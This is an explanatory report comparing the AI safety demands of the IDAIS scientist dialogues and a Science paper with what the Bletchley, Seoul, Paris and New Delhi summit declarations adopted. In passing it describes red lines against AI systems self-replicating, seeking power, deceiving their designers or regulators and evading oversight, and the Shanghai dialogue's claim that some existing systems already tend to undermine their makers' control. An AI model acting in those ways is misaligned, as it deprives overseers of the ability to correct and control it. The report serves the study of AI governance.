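# What AI scientists asked for and summit declarations left out: safety spending, registration, licensing, liability and compute triggers

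## The scientists' dialogues and the governments' summits

Since the autumn of 2023, two series of international meetings have dealt with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), senior AI researchers from China and the West meet for a few days and issue a joint statement advising governments. At the AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England and went on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, governments meet and agree on a declaration. The scientists released their first statement on 31 October 2023, and the Bletchley summit opened the next day.

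The scientists asked AI companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. They wanted developers to register the most advanced models with a public authority, and in one statement they asked for registration to be required once a model's training used more than a set amount of computation. They asked governments to be ready to license the most dangerous systems, so that nobody could develop one without permission, and to make developers liable for harm they could have foreseen. No summit declaration contains any of these five demands in the form the scientists proposed.

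The demands come from different documents whose authors only partly overlap, and by 2026 the scientists had stopped repeating most of them. Comparing the dialogues with the summits therefore requires first establishing who asked for what, and when.

### How a scientist dialogue works

Diplomats call talks between governments Track I, and unofficial meetings between experts from rival countries Track II. The experts in Track II meetings often know the officials but have no authority to negotiate. A scientist dialogue is a Track II meeting of researchers that ends in joint advice. The best-known precedent is the Pugwash conferences, which from 1957 brought Soviet and Western scientists together over nuclear weapons. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from its Beijing meeting, credits coordination between scientists and governments during the Cold War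 with having "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe".

Having no mandate can be an advantage. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers of such meetings. Its researchers expected talks between governments to involve too much bargaining for a discussion meant to find out what is true. They also advised organisers to look for non-partisan funders, so that the meeting would not be seen as an American or a Chinese project.

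The scientists' dialogues bind nobody. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to continue official talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The IDAIS scientists had recommended incident reporting two years earlier, but only governments can set up such a system.

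Four people founded IDAIS. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The Safe AI Forum organises the dialogues. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded it in 2023 inside FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation. According to FAR.AI's notice *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), the forum has since become an independent non-profit, with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, on its board.

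The Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to FAR.AI's page on the series, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Its funding comes from foundations. The Packard Foundation's grant record, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, reports two grants totalling $1,167,513 for the Forum's work on AI policy in general, both recommended by its partner Open Philanthropy. These foundations are all American, which fits somewhat poorly with the think tank's advice, although American money need not be partisan. Chinese institutions have contributed as hosts: the Beijing Academy of AI in 2024, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2025.

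Most signatories are professors, but not all. Karine Perset, who signed the first statement, heads AI work at the OECD, which advises its mostly rich member countries on economic policy, though the original list of signatories does not give Perset's post. Kwok-Yan Lam, who signed in Beijing and Venice, runs Singapore's AI Safety Institute, and Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice, is a senior executive at Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has signed three times. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing, and Sam Bowman of the American developer Anthropic signed in Venice. None of these signatures commits a ministry or a firm, but they make it hard to dismiss the statements as the work of academics who don't know how companies and governments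 operate.

On the second day in Beijing, the scientists also presented their text to senior Chinese officials and company heads, among them Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the developer 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's report *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The scientists held similar sessions with policymakers in Venice and with officials and executives in Shanghai. Zhang describes the IDAIS texts as a reference that many governments, including China's, have used in drafting policy and regulation, in FAR.AI's announcement of the Venice statement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. But this is a founder's assessment, and Zhang names no particular rule. The report that officials were enthusiastic also comes from the organisers.

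### Five meetings

The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Russell's research group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, published the resulting statement, with 19 signatories, in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The statement called for coordinated action on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. The signatories thought that AI might endanger humanity's existence within decades. They asked governments to monitor large data centres, track accidents, require independent audits, and define "red lines" that would force the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them, along with all its copies. Russell was blunter than the joint text, saying that developers who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems.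 Full stop."

Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, had joined the group by the time it met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. There, IDAIS participants named five red lines for AI systems. No system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, give substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or likelihood to do any of these. They wanted access to global markets to depend on whether a country's rules met a common standard, as determined by an international audit.

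The Venice meeting of 5 to 8 September 2024 focused on institutions and produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). Economists call something a global public good if it benefits every country, including those that have not paid for it. The scientists praised the two summits held by then, asked states to hold more, and added that states "must go further than they do today". They proposed agreements between national authorities on preparing for emergencies, a framework requiring developers of highly capable models to prove that the models are safe, and independent research into ways of verifying what developers and states claim.

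The scientists met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference, China's main AI event, to discuss deception by AI systems. They wrote that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the inclination to undermine their makers' efforts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, points out that earlier statements had placed such risks mostly in the future. Concordia's head, Brian Tse, took part in the dialogue and signed the statement, so the newsletter is not an independent source, but the Oxford and Beijing texts support its claim. The signatories asked for safety assurance from developers, red lines that outsiders could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design.

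The fifth dialogue, co-hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, met at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026 and was much more specific about who might do harm. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the full text in Chinese and English in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The scientists predicted that within a year criminals, terrorists and even lone individuals with minimal resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. Loss of control over AI systems, which was prominent in Shanghai, comes up only near the end of the text. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) also puts cyberattacks first and biology second, and includes loss of control in the "broader set of challenges ahead".

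### The paper in *Science*

Two of the five demands, licensing and liability, take their names from a paper that did not come out of the dialogues. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) set out a plan for research and regulation. *Science* published it on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. An earlier version had circulated online since October 2023, the month of the Ditchley Park meeting.

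Eight of the paper's 25 authors had already signed the Oxford or the Beijing statement: the four founders of IDAIS, along with Hinton, Dawn Song of Berkeley, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. The other 17 include the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and a number of machine-learning researchers. In China, Tsinghua's school of public policy and management published a translation of the whole text. It is fair to treat the paper as coming from the same circle as the dialogues, but less fair to call its contents "what the dialogues demanded", since most of its authors had signed neither statement and most signatories had no part in writing it.

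Bengio and colleagues argue that nobody knows how fast AI will advance, and that governments cannot wait to find out because writing a law takes longer than training a model. They therefore want strict requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain "capability milestones" and relax if progress is slow. The burden of proof falls on the developer, who has to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases are already used in aviation, medical devices and defence software. Bengio and colleagues think that people who disagree about how powerful AI will become can still agree to require them, because the maker of a weak system will have little trouble showing that it is safe.

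### Four summits

The joint texts from Paris and New Delhi drew far more signatories than those from the first two summits.

| Summit | Date | Host | Signatories of the joint text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the European Union |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Leaders' declaration: 10 countries and the European Union. Ministers' statement: 27 countries and the European Union |
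| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India | About 60 countries and organisations |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | India | More than 80 countries and organisations |

At Seoul, the leaders met in a small group, and the ministers' statement had one signatory fewer than the Bletchley declaration. In Paris, the United States declined to sign, as did the United Kingdom, which had started the series. None of the texts is legally binding, so governments could have mentioned the scientists' demands without changing any law, which makes the omission more striking in one respect.

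The scientists' dialogues and the governments' summits overlapped in several ways. The governments at Bletchley commissioned an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, and Bengio became its chair. Russell spoke at a session for policymakers, industry and academics in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, and Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises that session. The governments at the summits almost certainly knew what these scientists wanted.

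### Where each demand comes from, and how long it lasted

The table tracks the five demands across the statements and the *Science* paper. The Shanghai entries are based on summaries by the organisers and Concordia AI, neither of which mentions any of the five demands.

| Demand | Oxford, 2023 | Beijing, March 2024 | *Science*, May 2024 | Venice, Sept. 2024 | Shanghai, 2025 | London, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
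| One third for safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Softened to "a significant fraction" | Not in summaries | Dropped |
| Registration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept | Not in summaries | Dropped |
| Compute trigger | No | Yes, beside capability | No | No | Not in summaries | No |
| Licensing | Not by name | Not by name | Yes | Softened to possible expert approval | Not in summaries | Softened to delayed release |
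| Liability | No | No | Yes | No | Not in summaries | No |

The scientists first proposed a spending share at Ditchley Park. They asked leading developers to devote at least one third of their AI research and development to safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". The Beijing text has the same figure for companies and public funders. Bengio and colleagues kept the figure but applied it to "ethical use" as well as safety. In Venice, IDAIS participants dropped it and called instead for a set of global funds, with money from states, philanthropists and companies, that would grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. A company could pay into such a fund without changing its own research budget. By London, the only remaining request was that governments fund "sustained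 safety research", with no share specified.

Registration stayed in the scientists' texts longer. The Oxford version covers the creation, sale or use of any model above a capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives, so that governments can see risks that are now invisible to them. In Beijing the scientists extended it to training runs, which would require registration before a model is finished, and they wanted it to give governments ways to stop the spread and operation of dangerous models. The *Science* paper calls for registration of "key information" on frontier systems and their data sets throughout the life of each system. The Venice statement still includes model registration, but as one of a minimum set of measures that an international body would ensure states adopt. The London text omits registration. Its closest proposal is that authorities should get early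 access so they can test systems that might give serious help with biological weapons.

Of the five measures, the compute trigger has by far the weakest support in the scientists' statements. It rests on the word "compute" in the Beijing statement, which says registration should begin at "compute or capability thresholds" but gives no figure. Elsewhere the scientists wanted governments to monitor data centres and supercomputer use, but did not propose that a given level of computing power should trigger a rule. When they said what should trigger one, they nearly always chose what a model can do: capability milestones in *Science*, "early-warning thresholds" of capability in Venice, and cyber capability thresholds in London.

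The idea of licensing appeared before the word did. The English text from Oxford calls for developers to demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction", before deployment and during the training of the most advanced models, that their systems will not cross the red lines. The Chinese text of the same sentence goes further, requiring developers to prove this to obtain the regulator's approval. This amounts to licensing, though the text does not use the word, and 19 people signed it seven months before the *Science* paper appeared. The paper uses the word narrowly. It says governments "must be prepared to license" the development of exceptionally capable future systems, such as ones that could escape human control. This is a request for a power held in reserve, not for a permit for every new chatbot.

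Later versions are milder still. In Venice the scientists wrote that states "could" require independent experts to approve a safety case before further training or deployment of the more dangerous models. In Tsinghua AIR's text of the London statement, governments and developers would jointly set thresholds of cyber capability that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. The scientists wanted this fixed in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The London statement therefore asks for more than any summit has agreed to, but it would let governments postpone a release without giving them a general power to refuse one.

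Liability appears in the *Science* paper but in none of the four dialogue statements whose full texts are available in the sources above. Bengio and colleagues want developers and owners of frontier models to be legally liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, including foreseeable harms from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour its maker cannot predict. They also want developers to be liable if the claims in a safety case later prove false. The Venice dialogue came closest to this when the scientists suggested that AI engineers should have a personal duty to protect the public interest, as doctors and lawyers do. That duty would be a rule of professional ethics for individuals and would not oblige a company to compensate anyone.

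## What the summit texts say in place of the demands

A demand has *entered* a summit text if the governments commit to the same measure or encourage it. Counting encouragement sets a low bar, but a fair one because the texts are not binding. A demand is *diluted* if the governments share its aim but leave out the measure, for example by favouring more safety research without naming a share of anyone's budget. Otherwise it is *absent*.

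Whether the summit texts offer a substitute for a demand depends on what the demand was for. The scientists wanted a share of spending set aside to expand safety research, and registration so that governments would know which advanced models exist. A compute trigger settles in advance which models face stricter rules. Licensing lets an authority hold back a dangerous model, and liability makes developers pay for harm they could have prevented.

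The same test applies to the scientists' smaller demands. In the Oxford statement, IDAIS (2023) asked governments to monitor large data centres, require independent audits of frontier developers, and have any system that crosses a red line shut down. The *Science* paper adds whistleblower protection for employees who report dangers inside their own company. In Beijing and again in Venice, the scientists wanted access to global markets to depend on meeting common safety standards.

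There are five texts on the governments' side. The first is the UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The second and third are both on the Australian Department of Industry's page *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They are the leaders' declaration, with an annexed Statement of Intent on safety science, and the statement that ministers agreed the next day. The fourth is the Paris *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), and the fifth is the Embassy of India, Belgrade's text of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

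| Demand | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Paris statement | New Delhi declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third for safety | Diluted | Diluted | Diluted | Absent | Absent |
| Registration | Diluted | Diluted | Diluted | Absent (arguable) | Absent |
| Compute trigger | Absent | Absent | Diluted (arguable) | Absent | Absent |
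| Licensing | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Liability | Absent (arguable) | Absent (arguable) | Diluted (arguable) | Absent | Absent |
| Independent audits | Diluted | Diluted | Entered (arguable) | Absent | Absent |
| Monitoring of large data centres | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Whistleblower protection | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Shutdown at a red line | Absent | Absent | Diluted (arguable) | Absent | Absent |
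| Market access tied to safety standards | Absent | Absent (arguable) | Absent | Absent | Absent |

A government text from Seoul includes one of the demands and traces of several others. Four appear in none of the summit texts: licensing, data-centre monitoring, whistleblower protection and market access.

The compute trigger and market access first appeared in the Beijing statement, four months after Bletchley, so their absence from the Bletchley declaration means less than other omissions. Some of the measures may also not have belonged in a summit declaration. At Ditchley Park the scientists recommended registration and audits for "domestic regulation", and a parliament can pass such rules without a summit's agreement. But this explanation became weaker once IDAIS participants in Venice asked for an international body that would ensure states adopt registration. It never applied to market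 access, which only makes sense as an arrangement between countries.

### Responsibility without liability

The governments at Bletchley largely accepted the scientists' account of the danger. They wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it, and they listed problems of control alongside deliberate misuse. They also affirmed that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of those systems, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures".

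That phrase is the closest the Bletchley Declaration comes to liability, but it gives an injured person no claim and a regulator no power. The declaration applies the word "accountability" to developers' plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities. A company that has explained its plan has done what the governments encouraged, whether or not the plan works. Liability, by contrast, applies after precautions have failed. Someone who thinks the scientists' aim was to put responsibility on developers could still call the demand diluted rather than omitted.

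At Seoul the leaders recognised only a "particular responsibility", dropping the word "strong", but they extended it to organisations that deploy frontier AI as well as those that develop it. The next day the ministers went a little further and encouraged everyone involved to "assess, prevent, mitigate and remedy adverse impacts" of AI. "Remedy" is a term from the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, where it can include compensation. On that reading, the ministers shared the aim of repairing harm but created no duty to pay for it. On a narrower reading, a company remedies an adverse impact by patching the model, and the ministers' text keeps no part of the demand.

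### Outside testing without a veto

Of the scientists' demands, the one for audits came closest to being met. The Bletchley Declaration mentions safety testing and evaluations but leaves open whether anyone other than the developer should carry them out. On the summit's second day, leaders from ten countries and the European Union met a group of AI companies, and the British chair recorded the outcome in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The governments recognised their "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", before and after a model's release.

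Six months later, the ministers at Seoul recognised an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations", which is weaker than ensuring that evaluations happen. They also restricted the clause to models that "could pose severe risks" and left out the timing. But 27 countries and the European Union endorsed the Seoul wording in an agreed statement, compared with ten countries and the Union in the Bletchley session. The record of that session is a chair's account, as is the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), so neither is in the table. If the session record counted, the table would show independent audits entering at the first summit, in a stronger form than at the second.

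Whether an external evaluation counts as an audit depends on how much the evaluators can see. Testers may only receive a model and try to make it do dangerous things, which shows how it behaves but not how well the company protects it from theft or whether the company reported its own test results honestly. The Oxford scientists wanted auditors to examine information security as well as model safety. In Venice they added that auditors should have enough access to a developer's staff, systems and records to check its claims. The ministers at Seoul encouraged something close to the model-safety half of this. Under a test that accepts encouragement, the demand counts as "entered", but a reader who considers compulsion or access to records essential would call it "diluted".

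In none of the five texts do governments agree that anyone may stop a new model's release, even if an outside evaluator finds that it gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. Licensing is therefore absent from all five, although external evaluations would supply much of the evidence that a licensing authority needs.

The ministers recognised their role in setting up "frameworks for managing risks", a phrase that could cover either a licensing system or voluntary guidance. The governments at Bletchley had also left countries room to choose. They agreed that countries should consider the merits of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and that each could classify risks according to its "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

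"Proportionate" means that the burden of a rule should match the danger, and the scientists did not object to that. Bengio and colleagues wanted licensing only for exceptionally capable systems. Under the Bletchley wording, a government could license the most dangerous models and call this "proportionate", or decline to regulate them and call that "pro-innovation", so it is hard to count the wording for or against the demand for licensing.

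### Thresholds without a number

The Seoul ministers said more about thresholds. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the point at which a model's risks "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could bring a model to that point. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI.

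The ministers' criteria for assessing risk cover a model's capabilities, limitations and "propensities" (what it tends to do), its safeguards and how well they withstand attack, its foreseeable uses and misuses, the setting in which people use it, and its reach. They do not list training compute. A government could still use compute, because the ministers added "other relevant risk factors", but none of the three Seoul documents gives a compute figure.

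A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, but nobody can fully measure its capabilities until at least part of the training is over. The quality of its safeguards depends on work the developer may do even later. A rule based on the ministers' criteria would therefore be hard to apply before a training run starts, which is when the Beijing scientists wanted registration to apply.

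Still, the missing number is a small departure from the scientists' position, since they mostly preferred capability thresholds themselves. The larger difference is what happens when a model exceeds a threshold. In the Venice proposal, exceeding an early-warning threshold triggers stricter assurance, possibly including expert approval. The ministers attached no such duty, but promised to develop proposals "for consideration" before the Paris summit. Calling this "diluted" is generous, and the label is based on the shared aim of deciding in advance which models deserve special treatment.

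Some of the scientists' red lines are easier to recognise. In Beijing, IDAIS participants had ruled out self-copying and self-improvement by AI systems "without explicit human approval and assistance". Ten weeks later the ministers listed, among capabilities that could pose severe risks, "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". They also named deception and help with chemical or biological weapons, which both have counterparts in the Beijing list. They left out autonomous cyberattacks, and mentioned AI evading human oversight where the scientists had written about it seeking power.

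Researchers and companies were already discussing tests for autonomous replication, so the similar wording doesn't show that the ministers' drafters worked from the Beijing text. Where the two texts overlap, the scientists drew red lines that a system must never cross, whereas the ministers described capabilities that call for mitigation and further study.

The Oxford scientists demanded shutdown at a red line and also wanted governments to preserve the capacity for it. The ministers said they would work with developers on safeguards "such as the capacity for meaningful human oversight". The table lists the shutdown demand as "diluted" because a person who can oversee a system can perhaps also switch it off. But the ministers did not name an event that would require anyone to shut a system down, so a stricter reader could fairly mark the demand absent.

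### Transparency without registration

Through a register, an authority learns that a model exists, whether or not its developer announces it. At Bletchley the governments encouraged "context-appropriate transparency" about developers' plans for dealing with harmful capabilities, and they put "increased transparency by private actors" on their agenda. They did not specify who should receive the information or what it should include, so a company could satisfy the clause with a blog post.

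The leaders at Seoul came a little closer in the annex to their declaration, which the UK government published as *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). It lists steps that participants "may" take, such as sharing information about models, "including their capabilities, limitations, and risks as appropriate". Countries would share this information with each other, chiefly through public safety institutes. But the institutes can share only what they have, and the leaders did not oblige developers to give them anything. Both texts keep the aim of letting governments see more but leave out the instrument for achieving it.

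The same list includes "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents". The Oxford scientists had asked governments to track AI incidents, so this demand counts as included under the test, though the word "may" makes it very weak encouragement.

The summit texts give less support to other ways of finding out what AI developers are doing. Training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, so a government that monitors such centres might notice an unregistered training run. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, ministers discussed data centres only as an environmental matter, encouraging companies to use low-power chips and operate "environmentally friendly data centers". None of the five texts mentions whistleblowers. A government that did no more than follow the summit texts would therefore depend heavily on what developers chose to disclose.

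### Research without a budget, standards without a penalty

The governments agreed with the scientists on nearly everything about research except money. The Oxford statement calls for "a global network of dedicated AI safety research and governance institutions". The day after its release, the governments at Bletchley resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. At Seoul, the leaders declared a "shared ambition" to develop a network among key partners and supported efforts to create or expand safety institutes. A demand for such a network would therefore count as included in both summits' texts.

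The scientists had asked for at least a third of AI research and development spending to go to safety. Governments came closest to promising money in the Bletchley leaders' session, where they planned to invest in public testing capability and "other safety research", though only "depending on their circumstances". In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, ministers wrote that governments have a role in prioritising "financial investment" and "R&D" for "AI innovation" and should also consider legal frameworks for safe development. They acknowledged elsewhere a need to advance the science of AI safety, which is why the demand counts as diluted.

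None of these passages addresses companies' budgets. The Oxford figure applied first of all to leading developers, which employ many of the people able to do safety research and control the models those people would study. Public institutes can test models and fund academics, but expanding them doesn't change how a developer divides its own research between safety and capabilities.

The scientists proposed using market access to penalise countries that stayed outside the common standard. The leaders at Seoul favoured something close to the opposite, "interoperability between AI governance frameworks", which means making different national rules compatible enough for a company to comply with several at once. This makes it easier to sell across borders. The leaders also intended to promote "the development and adoption of international standards", which was already a familiar goal of governments,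 but their text omits the penalty that the scientists had added.

### What the companies signed at Seoul

The firmest promises made at Seoul are in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which no government signed as a party. The UK and Republic of Korea governments announced these voluntary commitments on behalf of 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing statement. In their own declaration, the leaders only "note" the commitments. Other organisations could sign later, and the UK government had added some by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began.

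Each company promised to publish a safety framework by that summit. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a model's risks become "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and describe what it would do as a model approached them. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risks below the thresholds.

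This pledge comes closer to licensing than anything in the government texts, because it sets a condition under which a model does not go ahead. But the company defines the threshold, assesses whether its model has reached it, and decides whether the mitigations are good enough. It should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". Under a licence, the developer would need approval from somebody who could refuse it. The pledge also falls short of shutdown at a red line, because the companies did not promise to recall or delete copies of a model already in use.

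The document's other commitments are similarly qualified. Companies should consider the results of external evaluations, "such as by independent third-party evaluators", again "as appropriate". They agreed to tell the public how they were carrying out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share the more detailed information with trusted actors such as their home governments. This is the closest any summit came to registration, and it could have been useful to governments, but developers keep considerable discretion over what governments receive.

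The companies promised "sufficient resources" and continual investment in their ability to meet the commitments, but did not commit a share of their research budgets. They may define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting of use or other factors, but the document does not mention training compute. One of its three headings states that organisations are "accountable" for safe development, but the text beneath it concerns internal governance and the assignment of roles, and gives outsiders no right to compensation. The companies undertook to reward third parties for finding flaws, but the document offers no protection to employees who might report a danger. It mentions insiders only as a threat to the secrecy of unreleased models.

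Four months later, the scientists in Venice described such voluntary commitments as an "existing patchwork" that their framework would build on and harmonise. They accepted the companies' basic method of setting thresholds and preparing responses, but wanted states to take over the parts the companies had kept for themselves.

### Paris and New Delhi

The ministers' proposals on thresholds were due before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains none. The governments there commended the work of Bletchley and Seoul, took note of the voluntary commitments launched at those summits, and said they would keep addressing risks to the integrity of information and working on transparency. That last promise has little to do with telling an authority about a training run, since it appears alongside a concern about false and misleading content. Someone who counts any mention of transparency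 could still mark registration as diluted.

The scientists' terms "audit" and "compute" both appear in the Paris text, in a list of subjects on which a new platform for public-interest AI would support technical assistance and training. The governments also welcomed an observatory for AI's energy use, which would gather information relevant to data centres for the sake of the climate and the power grid. Neither initiative advances the measures the scientists asked for.

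The lack of safety content was no surprise by the time delegates arrived. The newsletter Transformer had already published a draft dated 30 January in *Leaked*, which said the text "barely mentions AI risks". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the leaked text "bereft of firm commitments and concrete actions". Both descriptions are of the draft, but they also fit the final statement on every demand in the table.

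The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". In the relevant passage, headed "Secure and Trusted AI", the governments recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest". The last phrase could cover almost any law or none. Security is also a narrower idea than the scientists had in mind. In computing it usually means protecting a system from attackers, but the scientists were at least as worried about the harm a system could do to people.

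The fairly short declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. In six places the governments "take note" of an initiative, a phrase that by United Nations convention expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The initiative closest to the scientists' concerns is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone may adapt. A developer could use it to test a model before release, but the governments did not encourage this, so it doesn't count as even a weak form of audit. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) also found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

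That report put the number of endorsers at 86 countries and two international organisations, including the United States and China. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) later gave a total of 91. Many of these countries have no frontier developer to register or license, and their most pressing problem with advanced AI is getting access to it. The declaration reflects this in its aim of making "AI resources" cheaper and easier for every country to obtain, whereas the Beijing scientists had treated computing power as a possible reason to supervise a model.

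## Spending one third of AI research and development on safety

The governments at Bletchley and Seoul supported safety research without saying how much anyone should spend on it. The scientists asked for one third of AI research and development spending to go to safety. This is the only one of their five demands that includes a number, but it may be the hardest to check, because researchers disagree about which work counts as safety and companies publish little about their budgets.

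### Who should pay, and for what

The Oxford statement asks leading developers for a "minimum spending commitment". The Chinese text, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI released alongside the English, shows more clearly that the scientists meant a share of money.

In Beijing, IDAIS participants left out the word "leading", so the demand, read literally, covers any firm that develops AI. Bengio and colleagues again addressed "major tech companies" and public funders, and only they listed what the money should fund. Part of their list is research to make AI reliably safe, which includes overseeing systems that can produce false but convincing answers, making systems behave predictably in new situations, understanding how they work inside, and reducing bias. The rest would help governments and the public cope if that research falls short: tests for dangerous capabilities, methods of assessing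 risk, and defences against attacks that use AI.

The softer version that IDAIS participants proposed in Venice changes both the amount and the recipient. Their "significant fraction" could mean 5% or 50%, and the global funds they proposed were for independent research.

### The arithmetic

The scientists wanted each developer to devote at least one third of its yearly AI research spending to safety. A developer that meets this minimum exactly spends one dollar on safety research for every two it spends on other AI research.

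Suppose a company spends 2% of its AI research and development budget on safety, or $2 in every $100. To reach one third without cutting the other $98, it has to raise safety spending to $49, which is 24.5 times the old level, and the whole budget grows to $147. If the total stays at $100, safety spending rises to $33.33, almost 17 times the old level, and everything else shrinks by about a third. If non-safety spending stays fixed, a company that starts at 1% has to multiply its safety spending by 49.5, and one that starts at 3% by about 16.

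In the *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". If all other research is capabilities research, however, safety would get only half as much. They may have meant only that the two sums would be of the same order of magnitude. They may also have been thinking of research that is neither safety nor capabilities, such as fitting a finished model into a product, in which case each could get a third. But they mention no such category, and a company could use one to shrink the budget from which it calculates safety's share.

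One advantage of setting a share rather than a fixed sum is that safety spending grows with total R&D spending. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year. At that pace, any fixed safety budget soon becomes trivial by comparison.

### Staff, money or computing power

The size of a one-third commitment depends on which spending is counted. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final training runs for the models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. A third of the total is about $1.7 billion, while a third of the spending on final runs is under $170 million. A rule based on "the cost of training" could be read as covering only the final runs, which would cut the obligation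 by nine tenths.

Outsiders can rarely do more than roughly estimate what an AI company spends on safety research. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, but could not separate out staff costs. Without knowing what researchers are paid, nobody outside Anthropic can calculate its research budget, and the share spent on safety is even harder to determine.

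Counting people is simpler, but it doesn't show whether a safety team has enough chips to run its experiments. Counting computing power gives almost no weight to work that needs little of it, such as writing a safety case or thinking through how a system might fail. The word "spending" in the Oxford text suggests that the scientists wanted people and computing power counted in one total.

The harder problem is deciding which work counts as safety research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This makes a chatbot less likely to help with a crime, but it also makes it pleasant and useful, which is why people pay for it. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) lists the method among the company's current techniques for aligning AI, but says these techniques will not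 work on systems much smarter than the people judging them.

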